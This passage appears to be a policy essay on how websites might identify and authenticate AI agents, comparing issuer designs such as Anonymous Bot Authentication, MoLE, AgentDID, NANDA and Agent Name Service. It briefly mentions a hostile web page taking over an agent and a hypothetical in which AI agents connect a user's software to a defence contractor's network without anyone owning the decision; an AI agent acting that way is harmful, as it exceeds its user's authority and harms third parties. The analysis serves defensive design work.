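If a few issuers decide which agents to trust, one mistake can affect many sites, as DigiNotar's did. A similar failure happened in bot detection on 18 November 2025, when a faulty file in Cloudflare's system crashed the software that carries its customers' traffic and disrupted large sites, including ChatGPT and X, for about three hours. On some older systems, the fault instead scored every visitor as a bot, so sites that blocked bots also blocked people.

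Bad designs can also be hard to replace once everyone depends on them. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within Pakistan but took it down worldwide, because other networks accepted its false directions about where to send YouTube's traffic. Chan and colleagues use the case to warn about agent standards, noting that networks have been slow to adopt a version of the routing protocol that verifies such directions.

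It is only a guess that agent issuers will fail in these ways, and having fewer issuers has advantages. Mozilla could remove DigiNotar within days because it controlled one list. If thousands of sites kept their own lists, many would keep accepting a stolen key for months. Staufer and colleagues similarly note that nearly all the agents in the Index depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini, which creates shared points of failure but also lets evaluators concentrate on a few systems.

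However, testers who examine agents one at a time can miss a fault that the agents share. The reliability draft gives the example of a company platform on which employees build thousands of agents. A permissions template that grants too much access would affect all of them but would not show up in any single agent's profile. The draft therefore proposes a separate profile for the platform. An issuer that approves thousands of agents arguably needs one as well.

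### Redress for victims

The best argument for requiring AI agents to be identified is that they may harm someone. Arbel and colleagues imagine a man who lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. Three months later the FBI arrives, because some of the software involved had connected to a defence contractor's network. Several of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to having run the one that approved the connection. A victim in that position has no one to sue, and the law doesn't deter anyone from causing such harm.

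Being unable to trace a harmful agent to its operator is a serious problem, but the victim needs to find the operator after the harm, which doesn't require every operator to register with every site beforehand. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace operators through AI vendors. Investigators place a distinctive phrase or idea, called a canary, in something the agent will read. The vendor then searches its records for the canary and finds the account. In tests on real agents, simple canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to evade them. A second kind survived paraphrasing, and filtering it out made the agent worse at its task.

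The method would work for a copy of Goose that uses a model on a supplier's servers, but it offers little help against someone who runs both Goose and the model on their own computer. It also depends on vendors keeping records of what people's agents read, which reduces those people's privacy.

The railway hardly needs to identify the agent that buys the train ticket. The woman has an account, and her bank knows her name, so the railway can find her if her agent causes damage. Being able to seek redress is a stronger reason to demand identification from agents that make phone calls, send messages or connect to other people's systems without an account.

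### What a safety credential would contain

A credential that told a site something about safety would need to cover more than the operator's name, and different people could check its parts:

| What the credential states | Who could check it |
|---|---|
| Who answers for the agent | A bank or other body that already knows the operator |
| Which model, tools and permissions it uses | The hosting company, for a hosted agent |
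| What it may and may not do | The bank or site, by enforcing the limits itself |
| How it performed in tests, including tests with hidden instructions | Any competent assessor using published methods |
| When the claim expires and what has gone wrong so far | Anyone, if the record is public |

Splitting the work this way means no single company has to approve the whole agent. The assessors are the most likely to become new gatekeepers, since someone has to decide who is competent to assess agents. They may also have TRUSTe's problem, because the operators they judge would be paying them. Sites could reduce both risks by accepting any assessor that publishes its methods and results, and by comparing how often agents passed by each assessor later caused harm. Edelman made essentially this kind of comparison in his study of the TRUSTe seal, and he didn't need TRUSTe's permission to do it.

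The second row of the table is the hardest for an agent on a laptop. Block could publish test results for Goose, but the woman can edit her copy, so a site couldn't tell whether the results still applied. Only the maker of her computer or its operating system could prove that she hadn't changed anything, and relying on that proof would bring back the problem that led Google to drop Web Environment Integrity.

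The third row is easier to rely on for small purchases. If her bank refuses to pay more than £60 and the railway's token covers only one ticket, those limits hold even when she has rewritten the agent or a hostile web page has taken it over. Neither company would need to know which software she was running.

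## Designs that avoid a single gatekeeper

The railway may not need to know who the woman is, either. If it mainly worries about agents overloading its fare search, it only has to limit how much each agent uses it. Rescorla and Barnes start from this idea in Anonymous Bot Authentication, the rival to Web Bot Auth's signature protocol at the IETF. Other designs still identify agents by name but let many organisations vouch for them. Either way, websites still have to decide whose assurances to accept.

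### Vouching for an agent without naming it

Under Anonymous Bot Authentication, the woman's agent would reach the railway's fares in five steps:

1. The agent registers with an anchor, an organisation that vets agents against its own policy. The anchor might ask for proof of a registered company, a domain name or a payment of $100.
2. If the agent passes, the anchor signs an endorsement, which the agent can use at any number of sites.
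3. On its first visit to the railway, the agent deals with a moderator, the service that controls access to the site. It sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the moderator that the agent holds a valid endorsement without showing the endorsement itself.
4. The moderator checks the proof and issues its own credential, which is good for a limited number of requests.
5. The agent uses up the credential as it makes requests, and the moderator turns it away when nothing is left.

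The moderator learns which anchor vouched for the agent, but not which of the anchor's agents it is dealing with. If the railway accepts several anchors with equivalent policies, the proof can hide the anchor too. These proofs take a lot of computing, so the agent makes one only when it needs a new credential and uses the credential, which takes less computing, for everything else.

An agent that never shows its endorsement could try to redeem it again and again, collecting a fresh allowance each time. To prevent this, the proof includes a value called a nullifier:

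Nullifier = F(secret tied to the endorsement, railway.example, current time window)

The function F scrambles its inputs so that nobody can work back to the secret. An endorsement always gives the same nullifier at the railway within one time window, so the moderator can refuse a nullifier it has already recorded. The same endorsement gives a different nullifier at another site or in the next window, and nobody can match the two.

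Rescorla and Barnes build on MoLE, a set of protocols that engineers at Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare are writing. However, *MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) defines the nullifier using only the secret and the time window, without the site's name. An agent would then show the same value to every site in that window, and sites could link its visits by comparing records. Rescorla and Barnes have pointed out the omission, and Schlesinger and colleagues describe their protocols as "not final".

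### An example with 500 agents

Suppose a charity acts as the anchor for 500 agents, and the railway allows each of them 100 requests an hour. Together they can send at most

500 × 100 = 50,000 requests an hour

Between ten and eleven o'clock, 40 of the agents visit. The moderator records 40 different nullifiers and issues 40 credentials, so it can expect up to 4,000 requests. It can't tell which 40 of the 500 agents these are, or which requests came from the same agent. All the nullifiers change at eleven, so it also can't tell whether the same agents visit in the next hour.

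The moderator can still enforce the limit on each agent because the credential works like a prepaid card whose balance the moderator never sees. For each request, the agent proves that it has enough credit left and hands in the credential, and the moderator returns a replacement with one credit fewer. An agent that has made 100 requests can't produce the proof for another.

A single limit for the whole charity would work much worse. If the railway allowed the charity's agents a total of 4,000 requests an hour, one agent could use them all and leave none for the other 499.

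Even with this protocol, the woman's home IP address or unusual details of her software could identify her. A ticket tout can also get several endorsements. Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026), in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, give the resulting access as *X* × *E*, where *X* is the number of requests a credential allows before the moderator revokes it and *E* is the number of endorsements. A tout with 20 endorsements could make 2,000 requests an hour. If each endorsement cost $100, the tout would pay $2,000 once for as long as the endorsements lasted, which may be a good investment for someone reselling scarce tickets.

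### What a site can no longer do

Suppose one of the 40 agents uses its allowance to try stolen passwords. The railway can't add that agent to a block list or look up what else it did. Rescorla and Barnes accept this limitation and warn that patterns of abuse like this also become harder to detect.

MoLE offers a partial remedy. When the agent presents its credential, the moderator can cut the balance or decline to issue a replacement, and the agent can't redeem the same endorsement again until the window ends. In this example, the ban lasts at most an hour. A week-long window would allow longer bans, but an honest agent that lost its credential in a crash might also have to wait up to a week for another.

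The railway can't tell the charity which agent to expel, either. Schlesinger and colleagues plan to let moderators measure how much abuse comes from each anchor, but haven't yet written that part. The charity might then learn that its agents cause more trouble than most, but not which ones. If the charity couldn't fix the problem, the railway's only option would be to stop accepting its endorsements, which would punish all 500 agents.

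Cloudflare has made the opposite choice with its Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. The company's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) complains that agents hide their users from websites. Rijo reports that a new coalition is taking agent identity to the IETF, though nobody has named its members.

Anonymity also benefits the public, though. Critics of Web Bot Auth wanted to protect checks on pricing and discrimination, and Rescorla and Barnes also worry about government sites blocking bots that track law enforcement. Under their design, the railway couldn't tell a university's research crawler apart from other agents under the same anchor. It could still show all those agents different prices from the ones it shows people, unless the anchor also vouched for people.

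MoLE lets an agent present its user's own credential, and the site can't tell from the credential whether the user or her software is browsing. Any penalty for what the agent does falls on the user's own standing. That seems fair, since she chose to run the software, and she wouldn't have to register an agent at all.

### Where the power goes

The anchors decide who gets an endorsement. If an anchor required a registered company, the woman would be refused, however well the later steps protected her privacy. She could try another anchor, but neither draft gives her anyone to appeal to.

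When there are only a few anchors, each has a lot of power. But if there are many and every site accepts different ones, agents have to keep registering with new anchors, which Rescorla and Barnes call the least desirable outcome. They would be content with many anchors if sites settled on a few common policies, much as certificate authorities all follow the same minimum rules.

They also let a site act as its own anchor. Few agents would register with a small shop, but most would register with a network company that served millions of sites, such as Cloudflare, which could then be both anchor and moderator. The cryptography would stop Cloudflare from singling out one registered agent on a customer's behalf, but Cloudflare could still refuse to register an agent.

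An agent can only hide among others with the same kind of endorsement, so Schlesinger and colleagues suggest that the makers of browsers and other client software could disable an anchor's endorsements until enough clients hold them. This is sensible for privacy, but a small new anchor, such as a charity with 30 members, might find its endorsements unusable until it grew, and would struggle to grow without them. Browser makers would also again have a say in which issuers succeed.

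Each site can choose its own anchors under MoLE. It can risk trying an unfamiliar one because it can cut the allowances of agents that misbehave, whereas issuers of website certificates don't get that kind of trial.

Incumbents are writing these formats too. MoLE grew out of PACT, a project that *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* (Constantin, 2026) describes as a way to verify legitimate traffic without tracking users. *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* (TechSpot, 2026) names Shopify as a fifth partner, alongside Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google and Microsoft.

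These designs are at an early stage. Rescorla and Barnes warn that their draft has not had significant security analysis. Schlesinger and colleagues want users' anonymity to survive quantum computers, because an attacker could record today's traffic and identify the senders years later. Cloudflare's *The post-quantum future of web privacy* (2026) examines the same threat.

### Names that operators make themselves

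Some operators want sites to recognise their agents. With a decentralised identifier (DID), the woman can give her agent a lasting name without asking anyone's permission. In *AgentDID*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built and tested such a scheme for agents that deal with other agents, so the railway would need its own agent to use it.

The woman's software generates a key pair and creates the identifier. It then publishes a short document tying the identifier to her public key. The document goes on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. To claim anything more, she needs a verifiable credential signed by an issuer, such as one stating that the agent's operator has passed an identity check.

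The railway's agent answers her agent's first message with a random number. Her agent signs the number together with its credential, so a thief can't reuse an old reply. The railway's agent looks up her public key on the blockchain, then checks her signature and the issuer's. Xu and colleagues add a test of the agent's current state, such as its workload and the context it is working from, because a credential signed last month may be out of date.

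In a trial on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum blockchain, the scheme's delays stayed within seconds, and its estimated blockchain fees were less than one US dollar.

Xu and colleagues call this "trustless" authentication in their paper's subtitle, but they assume that the issuer does its job correctly. This leaves out the hardest part, which is giving the railway a reason to believe an issuer it has never heard of. Names also cost under a dollar each, so a tout could buy a thousand for less than $1,000. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of Moltbook, a social network for agents, where security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per person.

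The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry body, is developing a similar standard, KYA-OS. An operator can start with ordinary logins, then move up to DIDs and to credentials that state what a user has allowed an agent to do. The woman could sign that permission herself. But if the railway also wanted to know that she was a real person, someone else would have to confirm it. According to the foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026), Vouched, the company that donated the first version, sells identity verification. It could profit from a standard that creates demand for such checks.

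Independent operators may find it easier to take part in a W3C community group, proposed in April 2026, that plans to write a similar format and define levels of trust for agents. Anyone with a free account can join, according to W3C's *Agent Identity Registry Protocol Community Group*. W3C hosts the group but doesn't endorse its work, so sites can ignore it.

### Issuers that vouch for each other

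The NANDA index, a project led from MIT, would connect many registries instead of replacing them with one. Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025) call this arrangement a "quilt" in *Beyond DNS*. Each entry takes up no more than 120 bytes and points to a longer signed document describing what the agent can do and where to reach it. Companies can list their agents directly or send visitors to their own agent stores. Another entry type lets individuals list their agents without joining a company's store.

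A listing helps others find an agent but doesn't verify the agent's claims. To support those claims, Raskar and colleagues propose credentials from companies, consortia or certification bodies, each working within its own "trust zone". Issuers in different zones could sign each other's keys. If the railway trusted a group of universities that had signed a disability charity's key, the railway could accept an accessibility tool that the charity had approved. The charity wouldn't have to approach every website itself.

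The railway would then face the problem that led Google to restrict cross-signing, since one careless signature could admit an unexamined issuer. Raskar and colleagues also refer to "trusted whitelisted issuers", and someone has to write that whitelist. If each site writes its own, small issuers have to persuade thousands of sites to include them, but whoever keeps a shared list is a gatekeeper.

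The proposal handles the removal of bad agents better. Raskar and colleagues want credentials to last less than five minutes, so an issuer could cut off an agent by declining to renew its credential. Cutting it off sooner would require sites to check a list of revoked credentials. But an agent that ran all day would need at least 288 renewals (24 × 60 ÷ 5), and if the issuer's servers failed, every agent that relied on it would lose its credential within five minutes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also warns that frequent reissuing works poorly for long-running agents.

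### Names based on web domains

Agent Name Service, which the domain seller GoDaddy promotes and the Linux Foundation hosts, builds on the domain name system that websites already use. According to GoDaddy's *Why the agent economy needs a digital passport*, each agent has an ordinary website certificate for its domain and a private identity certificate tied to a particular version of the agent, such as v1.0.1.

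A registration authority approves the agent, and a public log records each version in the same kind of hash tree that certificate transparency uses. When the operator releases a new version, others have 24 to 72 hours to switch before the system revokes the old certificate.

The first certificate is trustworthy because of the browser makers' root programmes. The second is only as trustworthy as the registration authority, and sites would have to decide for themselves whether to rely on it. GoDaddy has a commercial interest in giving every agent a domain name, although domains are also a practical choice because they are cheap and anyone can buy one.

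Version certificates would suit a company that releases an update every month. They would be a nuisance for the woman, who would have to register again whenever she edited her copy of Goose. They also wouldn't prove that her laptop was running the registered version.

### A free issuer on the Let's Encrypt model

There are too few trusted issuers of agent credentials, so several researchers have suggested a free, automated one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which Australia's industry department commissioned from the Gradient Institute, points to Let's Encrypt as the closest model. It finds that companies can issue credentials to agents on their own platforms but have no incentive to do so for agents that people host themselves.

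Such an issuer could run some checks for almost nothing. It could send the woman's agent a random number to sign, and the signature would prove that the agent held its key. It could also confirm that she controlled a domain, as Let's Encrypt does, or an email address where sites could send complaints. In 2020 Let's Encrypt cost about 1.7 cents per website to run.

An issuer that only checked domains would add little to Web Bot Auth, in which operators already prove control of a web address without an issuer. Stopping one person from collecting thousands of credentials is harder. An issuer for agents can't ignore this problem, because sites want to limit how much each operator takes. Let's Encrypt can, because a thousand certificates for a thousand sites don't harm their visitors.

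Checking people costs more. If the issuer had 10 million users and paid $1 to check each person's identity document, it would spend $10 million, about three times Let's Encrypt's budget for 2020. The issuer could use phone numbers or existing accounts instead, but Porcelli objects in *Clear Human Web* (2026) that these cost an attacker no more than they cost an honest user.

Porcelli proposes relying on identity checks that governments already carry out. EU member states must offer residents a free digital identity wallet, which holds a credential unique to each person within that state. In Porcelli's design, the woman would show this credential once to an issuer and receive a limited batch of anonymous tokens. The issuer would sign the tokens without seeing them, so it couldn't recognise them later. Her agent could then spend them, and a site would learn only that some person was behind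 the request.

This would be the strongest of these designs against mass registration, but the per-person limit will hold only once wallets restrict each person to one pseudonym at the issuer. People could also rent out their tokens. Porcelli notes that this happened with Idena, an earlier scheme that made people take tests at the same time to show they were separate humans. Anyone without a European wallet would need another way to register.

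No free issuer could cheaply establish whether an agent was safe, what software it was running, or whether its user had authorised a purchase.

Funding is uncertain too. *AGTP-CERT* (2026), a proposal for agent certificates, notes that commercial certificate authorities are funded by recurring fees and Let's Encrypt by foundation money. DigiCert's *AI Agent Trust Overview* already covers short-lived certificates for agents, so a commercial market may develop first, but selling certificates to companies doesn't help someone with one agent and no budget.

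Large agent companies have little reason to pay for a service that helps their smaller rivals. Network companies have more reason, because a trusted issuer would leave them fewer applications to review, though it would weaken their own lists. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests a standards body with government funding, but finds that none has taken on the job. Public money would make the issuer less dependent on incumbents, but it could give a government a register of people who run agents, unless the issuer used anonymous tokens.

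Funding is probably a smaller problem than acceptance, at least for an issuer that runs only automated checks. A few million dollars a year is not much for a group of governments or technology companies. Let's Encrypt could start work because browsers accepted its certificates from the first day. An issuer for agents would need the same acceptance from Cloudflare, Akamai and the large online shops, which a grant can't secure.

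### How the designs compare

| Design | Cost to an individual | Resistance to mass fake registration | Removing a bad agent | State of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous Bot Authentication | Set by the anchor, such as a domain or $100 | As good as the anchor's checks | A temporary ban at one site | Early IETF draft |
| AgentDID | Under $1 in blockchain fees, plus any issuer's charge | Weak, unless an issuer checks people | Sites can block the name, but a new one is cheap | Trial on a test network |
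| NANDA index | Set by the issuer | Varies between issuers | The issuer stops renewing the credential | Specification and prototypes |
| Agent Name Service | A domain, plus any registration charge | Limited mainly by the price of domains | Revoking its certificate | Project hosted by the Linux Foundation |
| Free issuer that checks domains | A domain | Weak | Revoking its credential, though the operator can return under another domain | Nobody has built one |
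| Tokens based on state identity | Free with a European wallet | Strong, once wallets enforce the limit | A site can't single out one person | Proposal awaiting suitable wallets |

A site can permanently ban an agent only if it can recognise the agent, or the person behind it, when either returns. The same ability would let the site shut out a price researcher. For fare searches, I expect most of the harm to come from the volume of requests, so the anonymous designs seem to fit better. A bank that lets an agent move money has good reason to want an identifier that stays the same between visits.

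A site could also accept low-risk requests without requiring an endorsement from any issuer. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that sites stop blocking unknown agents by default and give anonymous personal agents free access, as they do for human visitors, within a rate limit set by each publisher. A ticket tout with thousands of IP addresses could collect thousands of these free allowances, so each would have to be small, and an agent that needed more could present an endorsement. Twenty free fare searches an hour would probably be enough for someone looking for a train.
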